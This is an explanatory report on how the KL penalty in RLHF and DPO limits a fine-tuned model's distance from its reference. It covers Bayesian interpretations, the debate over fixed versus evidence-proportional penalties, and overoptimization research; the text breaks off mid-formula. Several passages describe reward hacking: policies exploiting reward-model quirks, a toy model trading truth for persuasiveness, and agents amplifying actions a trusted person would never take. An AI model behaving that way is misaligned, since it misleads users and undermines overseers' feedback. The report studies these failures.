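# Should a fine-tuned model move from its base model only as far as the feedback warrants?

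## How feedback moves a model away from its starting point

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which predicts text, into an assistant. It does this mostly by making responses that people like, or that pass an automatic check, more likely. Each change moves the model away from its starting point, and developers usually limit how far it can move. The most common limit is a penalty on distance from the starting point, with the same coefficient for every prompt and piece of feedback. An open question is whether the limit should instead vary, letting the model move further where the feedback is more confident, consistent and plentiful.

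### From predicting text to comparing answers

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

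The first step from a base model to a fine-tuned one is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, written by people or other models, and continue training the network to predict the next token, but only on the response tokens. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3 used about a million.

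Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So the next stage uses preference pairs. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks one, and the dataset keeps the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Training on such data is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training recipes now have many more stages, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the distance penalty described below.

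### From choices to rewards

To learn from pairs, a developer needs some assumption about how choices relate to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number, its reward r, and makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the reward difference. Equal rewards give a 50% probability of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

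A reward model is a network that estimates these numbers. Developers usually take the SFT model, attach a small output layer that produces a single score, and adjust the weights until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The finished reward model can score any response, including kinds no annotator ever saw, which makes it both useful for training and risky.

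### The price of distance

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the problem with training the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) only to maximize reward. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the text loses fluency and variety. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for restraint, which is that a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy soon produces text unlike that.

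The usual remedy measures distance by the KL divergence. Sample responses from the policy π, take for each one the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under a frozen reference model π_ref, and average:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the average runs over responses from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and becomes large when the policy puts weight on responses that are improbable under the reference. It is not a true distance. Swapping the two models generally changes the answer, and there is a further oddity that will matter below.

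Training then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues describe it as setting how much reward justifies a given departure.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit under one average, E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]. Now define Z(x) as the sum, over all possible responses, of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). It is the constant that makes the reweighted reference model add up to one. With it the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and that reweighted distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two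 distributions coincide. So the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

In a simple case, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, and the reward of A exceeds that of B by 1. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7, so A rises from 50% to 73%, at a KL divergence of about 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, so A rises to 99.995% and the divergence to about 0.69 nats, nearly the maximum for this case. When β = 1, the policy stops at 73% because going all the way to A would add 0.5 to the expected reward but incur a KL penalty of 0.69, whereas stopping at 73% adds 0.23 and incurs a penalty of 0.11.

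Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people pick A over B 73% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that starts out giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 73% of the time too. At β = 0.1 it gives A almost always, although people choose B more than a quarter of the time. This is not obviously a fault, because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, a developer may want a model to recognize a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it in half its answers.

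Even with β fixed, larger reward differences move the policy further from the reference model. The log-ratio gap is the policy's log-odds of A over B minus the reference model's, and at the optimum it equals the reward difference divided by β. The formula has no term for uncertainty about the reward, so a reward difference of 1 moves the policy equally far whether it rests on one annotator's choice or on a thousand choices.

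### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same solution, read backwards, removes the need for a separate reward model. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it takes far too much computation to evaluate. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. If g is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(β·g). Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimises −log σ(β·g), averaged over the pairs. This is the same loss used to train the reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the rewards.

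The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−β·g) on each pair. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so g is zero and every pair begins with a weight of one half. The weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair as the annotator did, falling to 0.27 when β·g reaches 1. It therefore depends on how well the policy has already learned the preference, not on the quality of the label. Lambert lists this as a weakness of DPO, because a pair of nearly equal responses is treated the same as a pair in which one response is much worse. Several later variants exist mainly to change this.

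### Distance from which model?

The reference model is usually the SFT model, as in the DPO paper, rather than the base model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frozen snapshot of the policy, typically taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. Lambert says some developers use an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint instead. A penalty for moving away from such a model does not measure distance from the base model.

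The KL penalty in preference training is usually measured from the SFT model rather than the pretrained base, but the wording in the literature makes this easy to miss. Korbak and colleagues describe a penalty towards a "pretrained" model, and the DPO paper refers to a "base reference policy" before it specifies the SFT model. The SFT stage normally has no KL penalty (β is zero), though a developer can add one. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes that standard SFT contains nothing that explicitly holds the model near its starting point.

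A policy's divergence from its reference model can be very different from its divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model gives some response 1% of the time, SFT raises that to 50%, and preference training at β = 1 raises it to 73%. The final policy's KL divergence is 0.11 nats from the SFT model, which is what the penalty measures, but about 2.8 nats from the base model. The divergences for the two stages, 1.6 nats for SFT and 0.11 for preference training, add up to only about 1.7, because the KL divergence across two stages can be larger than the sum of the divergences for each. A developer who knows only the divergence from the reference model therefore cannot work out the divergence from the base model. The penalty even applies to a policy that moves back towards the base model, since that too is a departure from the reference.

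### Four things that "strong evidence" can mean

"Strong evidence" can refer to at least four different properties of feedback. The principle that a model should move further on stronger evidence seems reasonable, but it is hard to apply without saying which property is meant.

One response may be far better than another, as a working program is better than one that crashes. A choice between the two doesn't record how much better. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices don't show which preference is stronger (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025). The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the size of an improvement can be inferred from how often people choose it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that a slight improvement and a vital one can be chosen equally often. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer with a typo corrected,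 and 95% prefer one with a dangerous drug dose corrected, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both corrections a reward difference of about 2.9.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the relevant quantity as the probability that an annotator prefers a response, averaged over the whole population of annotators. If every annotator has a settled opinion, this average is the share who prefer that response. A share of 60% may accurately reflect a divided population, in which case more labelling will not raise it to 90%.

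The share of labels that favor one response is a more precise estimate of the true share when there are more labels. For m independent labels and a true share p, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* sets out. Three votes out of five and 300 out of 500 both come to 60%, but the standard error is about 22 percentage points in the first case and about 2 in the second. Real preference datasets, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, typically hold only one comparison for any given pair. A single comparison can't show how much labelers agree about a pair.

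Feedback can be unreliable because annotators may be careless or lack a stable view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where people had marked one response "much better", because the "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent. The sample is tiny, and people may well waver on this kind of task. Still, Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% between different annotators in two early RLHF projects, so some of the apparent disagreement between annotators may come from individuals being inconsistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee reliability either, since an automatic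 judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

Strong preferences and agreement among annotators can go together, but how closely they do is an empirical question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test on HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset in which several annotators grade which of two responses is better and by how much. The test hid one annotator's grade and kept only the pairs where all the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. Their strong grades predicted the hidden grade better than their weak grades did, by 3.65 percentage points (95% interval about 3.0 to 4.3). The effect is clear but small. It might be larger across the whole dataset, since the test covered only pairs where the visible annotators already agreed. Even so, weighting comparisons by stated strength could produce quite a different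 model from weighting them by agreement.

### What can go wrong on the way

Two kinds of failure come up whenever people argue about how far a model should move, and they need separate names.

Overoptimization is training past the point at which a higher measured reward still means better responses. Quality first rises with the reward, then falls while the reward keeps climbing. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on fresh prompts, but the reward only approximates quality. The symptoms include long, confident but unhelpful answers, and strings of rare tokens that score well because of quirks in the reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace the problem to coverage. Annotators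 have compared only some of the possible responses, and the policy drifts towards others, where the reward model is inaccurate.

Value drift is a change in the values a model expresses during post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues introduced the term in this sense in *Value Drifts* (2025). They asked models value-laden questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", at successive points in training and recorded whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They describe a model that is neutral on immigration before post-training and supportive of it afterwards. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward. A developer may have wanted the change, or may have caused it by accident by using a dataset chosen for other reasons. Value drift is measured from the base model, so it includes changes during SFT, before there was any reference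 model to stay close to.

### The question and the main positions

People disagree about whether the distance a policy moves from its reference model should depend on the strength of the feedback, and about which of the four senses of strength should count. Supporters of proportional updating think it should, and can cite Korbak and colleagues and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which interpret the penalised objective as a Bayesian update of the starting model. Defenders of a fixed penalty say that a single β, or a single budget of KL divergence for the whole run, is simpler and limits overoptimization well enough. Advocates of pessimism, including Huang and colleagues, consider distance a poor measure of what the data leave unknown. Where a response's reward is uncertain, they would score the response by a low estimate of that reward. A fourth group works with verifiable rewards,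 which come from an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer. They hold that the constraint keeping the model near its reference can be loose or absent where the check can be trusted.

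## The case for moving in proportion to the evidence

Supporters of proportional updating begin with how a reasonable person changes their mind. The stronger the evidence, the more an opinion should shift, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty already works this way. The reference model corresponds to the earlier opinion, the reward to the evidence, and the trained policy to the resulting opinion.

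### Training as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true) and rescales the products so that they add up to one. To apply the rule to a reward, Korbak and colleagues need an event whose probability depends on the reward. They take one from control as inference, a framework that recasts decision problems as probability problems. The event can be pictured as an inspector accepting a response y, which happens with probability exp(r(y)/β). A probability can't exceed one, so the proof assumes that rewards are never positive. This is a minor restriction when rewards have a maximum, since subtracting that maximum from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The published proof sets β to 1 and absorbs any other value into the reward.

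Suppose the reference model writes a great many responses and the inspector throws out the rejects. By Bayes' rule, the share of response y among the survivors is

P(y | accepted) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. This is the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Take the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, and give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of −1. At β = 1 the inspector accepts every A and 37% of the Bs, so A makes up 73% of what survives.

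Throwing out responses gets slow when few of them pass, so developers adjust the policy instead. The second half of the proof connects this to the usual training objective. Write the acceptance rate as an average over the policy's own responses, Z = E[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log Z ≥ E[r(y)/β] − KL(π‖π_ref).

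The right-hand side is the penalised objective divided by β. It falls short of log Z by KL(π‖π*), the policy's divergence from the Bayesian posterior, so raising the objective closes that gap. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior that is too large to compute. In the two-response example, log Z is −0.38. A policy that hasn't moved scores −0.50, while one that gives A 73% of the time scores −0.38 and closes the gap.

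For Korbak and colleagues, much of the appeal is that this separates two mistakes. A developer can choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one and then train a policy that fails to match it. Choosing the target becomes a separate decision, and exp(r/β) is only one possible likelihood. If a model must never curse, the likelihood can be 0 for any response containing a curse and 1 for everything else. The policy then stops cursing and keeps its other responses in their old proportions. In a forum post about the paper, Korbak suggested also using the reward model's uncertainty, so that the policy updates a lot on precisely known rewards and only slightly on doubtful ones. This is the fullest form of proportional updating, but it goes beyond the proof, where the reward is a known number.

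Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why expected reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. The formula for the optimal policy does produce this relationship in the simple case where rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is s, the optimal policy gains s²/β in average reward at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s·√(2·KL). The limited guidance on β is a more serious gap, because β determines how much a reward counts as evidence.

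### Feedback as a condition on predicted text

Evan Hubinger and colleagues build on this result in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They want to use a language model as a predictor of text, steered towards useful predictions, and they worry that reinforcement learning might turn it into an agent with its own goals. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the trained model still predicts text, but text that meets some condition, as though it had observed that the condition held. A KL penalty appeals to them because, if the mathematics holds up in practice, training with it produces such a model. They interpret β, the penalty's weight, as controlling how strongly the model updates on the observation. A large β means a small update, and with no penalty the model treats the observation as certainly true.

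They also propose a way to give rewards a definite meaning. People estimate the probability that a response has some property, and the developer uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the likelihood exp(r) then equals the estimated probability. If raters think one answer is 90% likely to be accurate and another 30%, training triples the odds of the first answer over the second. When nobody can supply such estimates, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least using a bounded reward, which caps the update. At β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 can't change the odds between any two responses by more than a factor of e.

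Most rewards are more ambiguous than this. A reward for helpfulness fits the conditions "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well, which matters to anyone who treats post-training as evidence about a persona. Hubinger and colleagues also point to mode collapse, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning converges on one successful kind of response and rarely produces others that would have scored just as well. An exact Bayesian update wouldn't do that, so real training departs from the theory in at least this respect.

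### From votes to movement

Applied to annotators' votes, the Bayesian reading gives definite numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefers A to B, then A's reward exceeds B's by log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this difference into the optimal policy gives

policy's odds of A over B = reference model's odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

If 6 of 10 annotators prefer A, the odds p/(1 − p) are 1.5 and the reward difference is their natural logarithm, 0.405. Suppose the base model chooses A and B equally often. With β = 1, the tuned policy chooses A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the policy chooses A 98% of the time.

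| Share preferring A | Reward difference | Policy's share of A at β = 1 | Policy's share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 2.197 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, a 51–49 split moves the policy about as far as a 60–40 split does at β = 1. The log-ratio gap still grows with agreement, but a reader of the output couldn't tell a 70% majority from a 90% one, because the policy gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time in both cases. A reader of Hubinger's work suspected that ordinary RLHF resembles a Bayesian update on an imaginary dataset in which every example appears 50 times. The algebra supports this, because raising a likelihood to the power 1/β has the same effect as observing the evidence 1/β times.

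The policy matches the votes at β = 1 only because the reference model gave both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives A 10% of the time, a 60% share of the votes raises that to only 14%. If it gives A 90% of the time, the same votes raise that to 93%, well above the 60% of annotators who preferred A. This is how two independent sources of evidence should combine. It is harder to defend when the reference model learned from demonstrations by the same annotators, because their preferences are then counted twice.

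Many datasets record only the winner of each comparison, so a 60–40 question gets the same label as a settled one. A developer who treats that label as certain sets p to 1, which makes the reward difference infinite. In DPO, the loss −log σ(β·g) then keeps falling as the log-ratio gap g grows, so no finite gap minimises it at any positive β. If this loss is instead averaged over all ten votes, six one way and four the other, it has a minimum where σ(β·g) = 0.6. That means a gap of 0.405 at β = 1 and 4.05 at β = 0.1. Real training on single winners does stop at a finite gap, but its size depends on factors such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and what the network learns from other pairs.

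### Ten votes and a thousand

The formula does not depend on the amount of feedback, so 6 votes out of 10 and 600 out of 1,000 move the policy equally far. This is a problem for anyone who cites the proof as a reason to move further when there is more feedback. The only prior in the proof is the reference model, which is a distribution over responses. Updating a belief about the annotators as their votes came in would require a second prior.

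A Beta(a, a) prior over the share p acts like 2a votes already counted, half for each response. After k of m real votes for A, the estimated share is (k + a)/(m + 2a). With a Beta(10,10) prior, 6 votes out of 10 give 16/30, or 0.533, and 600 out of 1,000 give 610/1,020, or 0.598. If the base model is equally likely to choose either response, these estimates are also the policy's probabilities of choosing A at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the probabilities become 79% and 98%. The prior also keeps rewards finite when the votes are unanimous, since 10 out of 10 give an estimate of 0.667 and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 0.990.

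A consistent supporter of proportional updating would therefore aim for a log-ratio gap of

g = (1/β)·log[(k + a)/(m − k + a)].

β would be the same everywhere, preferably 1, so that each piece of evidence counts once. With no votes, the gap is zero and the policy stays where it was. As votes accumulate, the gap approaches the log-odds of the true share, divided by β. The policy moves little when votes are few or closely split. The rule simplifies by converting the average estimate of the share into a reward, and other ways of averaging over an uncertain reward can produce a higher one.

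Much of the difficulty of choosing β is now in choosing a. With a = 1, 6 votes out of 10 give an estimate of 0.583, and with a = 100 they give 0.505. A developer could set a by looking at how widely vote shares vary between pairs, but this requires several votes per pair, and typical datasets have one. Counting the evidence is also harder than simply counting the votes on a pair, because a reward model pools information across pairs. A single vote on two pancake recipes may be supplemented by thousands of votes on other recipes. The relevant m is therefore some effective number of votes, which can't be determined from the Beta formula.

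The rule also assumes that votes measure how divided the public is, but sometimes they are noisy evidence about a fact. Suppose exactly one of A and B is correct, and each annotator independently picks the correct one 60% of the time. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. A 6–4 result leaves two net votes for A and odds of 2.25, or a 69% chance that A is correct. A 600–400 result leaves 200 net votes and odds of more than 10^35. The same 60% share can therefore justify near certainty about a fact but only a modest move on a matter of taste. Annotators share misconceptions, so they are never fully independent, and the second figure is far too high for any real dataset. Still, a small β looks less like exaggeration when annotators are judging a question that has a correct answer.

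### Should a policy match the evidence or act on it?

When Korbak posted the argument on a forum for AI safety researchers in 2022, the sharpest disagreement was over whether a policy should spread its probability across responses at all. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, liked separating the choice of a target from the process of approximating it. But he thought training should often converge on the single response that looks best given the model's beliefs.

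If 60% of people prefer A to B, a policy that always gives A suits a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while a policy that gives A 60% of the time and B the rest of the time suits them 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A person's confidence should track the evidence, but someone who is 60% confident that the left-hand road is quicker should take it.

Christiano called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack". He argued that a developer who wants ten varied samples should reward variety, since there is no particular reason to expect resemblance to web text to produce it. He did think the penalty was useful for keeping the policy exploring and for slowing its changes enough that the reward model, and perhaps a human overseer, could keep up. But these uses concern the course of training, and neither is a reason for the policy to finish at a distance from the base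 model proportional to the evidence.

Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, raised the case of models that take actions and receive results, such as those that interact with a search engine or a person. He thought developers do want an optimal policy for these models. Korbak attributed the disagreement to different views of what a model is for. If it is a decision-maker, and training on text was only a step towards building it, staying close to the original distribution is useful only as a means to an end. If it is an oracle that people consult, staying close to the knowledge and habits of inference in human writing may be valuable in itself.

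Kirk replied that the paper hadn't given this as its motivation or explained why collapse onto the best response, rather than a poor one, would be bad. He thought of the KL term as an optimisation hack, though he allowed that its success might mean people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along. Another reader contrasted a weather forecast, which should spread its probability over several outcomes, with a route through a maze, which should be the shortest one.

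Kirk's argument is the stronger one. The proof identifies the distribution that the penalised objective aims at, but a developer who would rather have the best response can reject that objective. The case for proportional updating looks strongest when very many people ask the same model a contested question, because if the model always gives the majority's answer, the minority never gets its own. Even then, a response that explains both views might be better than either A or B, and a developer could not find it by weighing the votes on A and B, however carefully.

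Hubinger defended the penalty for a different reason. Christiano advised capturing what one cares about more accurately and then optimising it, which assumes that people will eventually give good feedback even on hard matters such as telling the truth. Hubinger didn't expect that to succeed. If he is right, staying near existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. Korbak made the related point that web text may already roughly match human preferences, in which case a reward model needs to be reliable only on text that resembles web text. He added that a good Bayesian wouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

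This argument is stronger than the one from variety, but it makes how far the model should move depend on how reliable the reward is. If annotators can't spot a false claim, a thousand unanimous votes from them are poor evidence of what is true, even though they are strong evidence of what annotators like.

Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, doubted that the form of the penalty mattered much while RLHF was changing policies only slightly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits the size of each training step, and with suitable settings a developer could drop the KL term from the reward. Korbak answered that such implicit limits still amount to updating a prior. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the formal result extends to step limits or early stopping, although they suspect the difference is small in practice.

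Developers have also chosen β by methods that have little connection to Bayesian inference. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first application of RLHF to language models adjusted β automatically during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Because the developer sets that target, weak feedback can move the policy as far as strong feedback does.

### When the reward or the prior is wrong

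An exact Bayesian update can still give a terrible policy if one of its inputs is bad. This problem came up in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Shlegeris accepted the exponential formula for the optimal policy but found penalised training "kind of unprincipled". Lawrence Chan replied that the penalty encodes an assumption that the starting policy is reasonable, and pointed to the Bayesian equivalence. David Dalrymple observed that the penalty gives no protection if its weight is close to zero and leaves the feedback without effect if its weight is enormous.

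An example of Chan's suggests that the KL penalty may have no good intermediate setting. He imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. If we sample from the original model and keep only sentences that score above 99, the chance of getting the bad one is 1 in 10,000. With a KL penalty, if all the sentences start out equally likely, β must exceed about 7,200 to keep the bad sentence below half of the output. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst.

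The exponential likelihood does not discount implausible rewards, so one absurd score counts as overwhelming evidence. Rewards computed directly from votes would be safer, because under the Beta(10,10) prior even 1,000 unanimous votes produce a reward difference of only 4.6. But a reward model fitted to those votes can still produce an absurd score for a response that nobody has voted on.

A network may also be unable to represent the posterior. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a toy model with three components. One produces text optimized for both truth and persuasiveness, one for truth alone, and one for persuasiveness alone. The reward measures only persuasiveness. Selecting the model's most persuasive samples also selects truer ones on average, because the two qualities are correlated in its original output. But if training can change only the weight on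 each component, it puts all the weight on the most persuasive one, and if that component ignores truth, the average truth score falls to zero. Marks attributed the result to the toy model's inability to represent the Bayesian posterior, and doubted that it had much to do with the overoptimization people observe in practice.

The prior can fail as well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose KL penalty ties it to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has too little data to rule out much, so it gives meaningful probability to actions the person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify them. In this report's notation, if a bad response starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its reward is 10 higher than that of every alternative, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces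 it 96% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues find that preventing such an agent from reaching near-maximal reward takes a fairly tight limit on the KL divergence, and that more training data for the imitator lets developers loosen it only extremely slowly. This is mainly theory about advanced agents, and it doesn't measure how today's assistants behave. But it bears directly on Hubinger and Korbak's reply, because the imitator is as well-behaved a prior as a Bayesian could ask for. A probability of 1 in 1,000 can mean that the trusted person rarely does something, or that the imitator is uncertain whether they would ever do it, and multiplying by exp(r/β) treats both cases the same way.

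## The case for a single penalty or a fixed distance budget

Proportional updating requires a developer to know how many votes a comparison is effectively worth, how often annotators make the same mistakes, and whether those annotators can judge the question at all. A limit on distance requires none of this, because the developer can measure the KL divergence using only the base and fine-tuned models.

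An estimate of confidence in the feedback can also be wrong. If the policy may move further where the feedback looks reliable, it will move too far wherever the estimate is too high. This can happen when annotators share a misconception, because their agreement makes the feedback look reliable.

Even with a single β, the policy moves less where the reward model has learned that annotators are nearly evenly split, although β does not adjust for how much data supports a reward difference.

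Moving a model further from its base can also make it lose earlier skills, however good the feedback is. The RLHF Book cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that the amount a model forgot of its earlier skills closely tracked its KL divergence from the original model (R² = 0.96). Even a thousand unanimous votes on how to write a polite email don't make it more acceptable for the model to lose its ability to do arithmetic.

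A developer can limit distance with a penalty or with a budget. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount, β, from the reward for each nat of distance, so the final distance depends on the reward. The optimal policy has the same exponential form under a budget, but β is then whatever value makes the distance equal the budget.

### Holding the distance constant

Developers used budgets in some of the earliest work on training language models with human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize text and to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In the style tasks, they asked people to judge only the style, so besides the usual reasons for a KL penalty, they needed one to keep the text coherent and on topic.

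Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1·e)

The clip function keeps e between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by the maximum of 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. When the policy is too close to its starting point, β falls in the same way.

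The target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For the summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They don't report basing these choices on how well people agreed, and agreement was poor. When choosing the most cheerful of four continuations, the researchers matched the hired labelers 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Still, after training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons was not detectably better than one trained on 5,000 (52% to 48%).

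This is good evidence that a crude budget can work with noisy labels. But both models had the same 10-nat target, so it doesn't show whether the additional data could have justified moving further from the base model.

A KL target also removes some of the proportionality that a fixed β provides. If every reward doubles, the controller eventually doubles β, and the optimal policy stays the same. If noisy labels produce a reward model that predicts only small differences between responses, the controller lowers β until the policy reaches the target KL anyway. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled each reward model to have a variance of 1, which discards the same information about the scale of the rewards even when β is fixed.

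Controllers can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that in a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05, the policy moved so far from the original that the penalty came to outweigh the reward, which began to fall partway through training.

Fixed penalties have problems too. In the experiments for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a fixed penalty strength that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was negligible in comparison. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They eventually built a hard limit into the network so that the policy could not exceed its distance budget.

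### The coefficients people use

Most developers have nevertheless gone back to constant penalties. The RLHF Book reports that TRL, Hugging Face's open-source post-training library, once included the adaptive controller but dropped it in a rewrite. The open-instruct code from the Allen Institute for AI uses a fixed β of 0.05. Many recipes for verifiable rewards have no KL term. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which implements a reinforcement learning method popular for such rewards, sets β to 0 by default.

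DPO software also applies one β to the whole dataset. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5 and uses 0.1 in its example. EasyDeL, another open library, also uses 0.1 as its default, but ServiceNow's *LanguageModelDPOLossConfig* lists a default of 1.0.

This is a large disagreement, because the same reward difference calls for a log-ratio gap ten times as large at 0.1 as at 1.0.

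None of these defaults depends on the data. Some researchers have proposed setting β separately for each comparison, but a developer who accepts the default will use the same value for specialists' medical judgments as for casual clicks. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers a loss designed for noisy labels, but the developer still supplies a single error rate for the whole dataset.

### How far is too far?

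A budget is useful only if the developer can find a good one. The classic evidence on this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

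They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With both methods the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold reward R well:

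best-of-n: R = d(α − γ·d)

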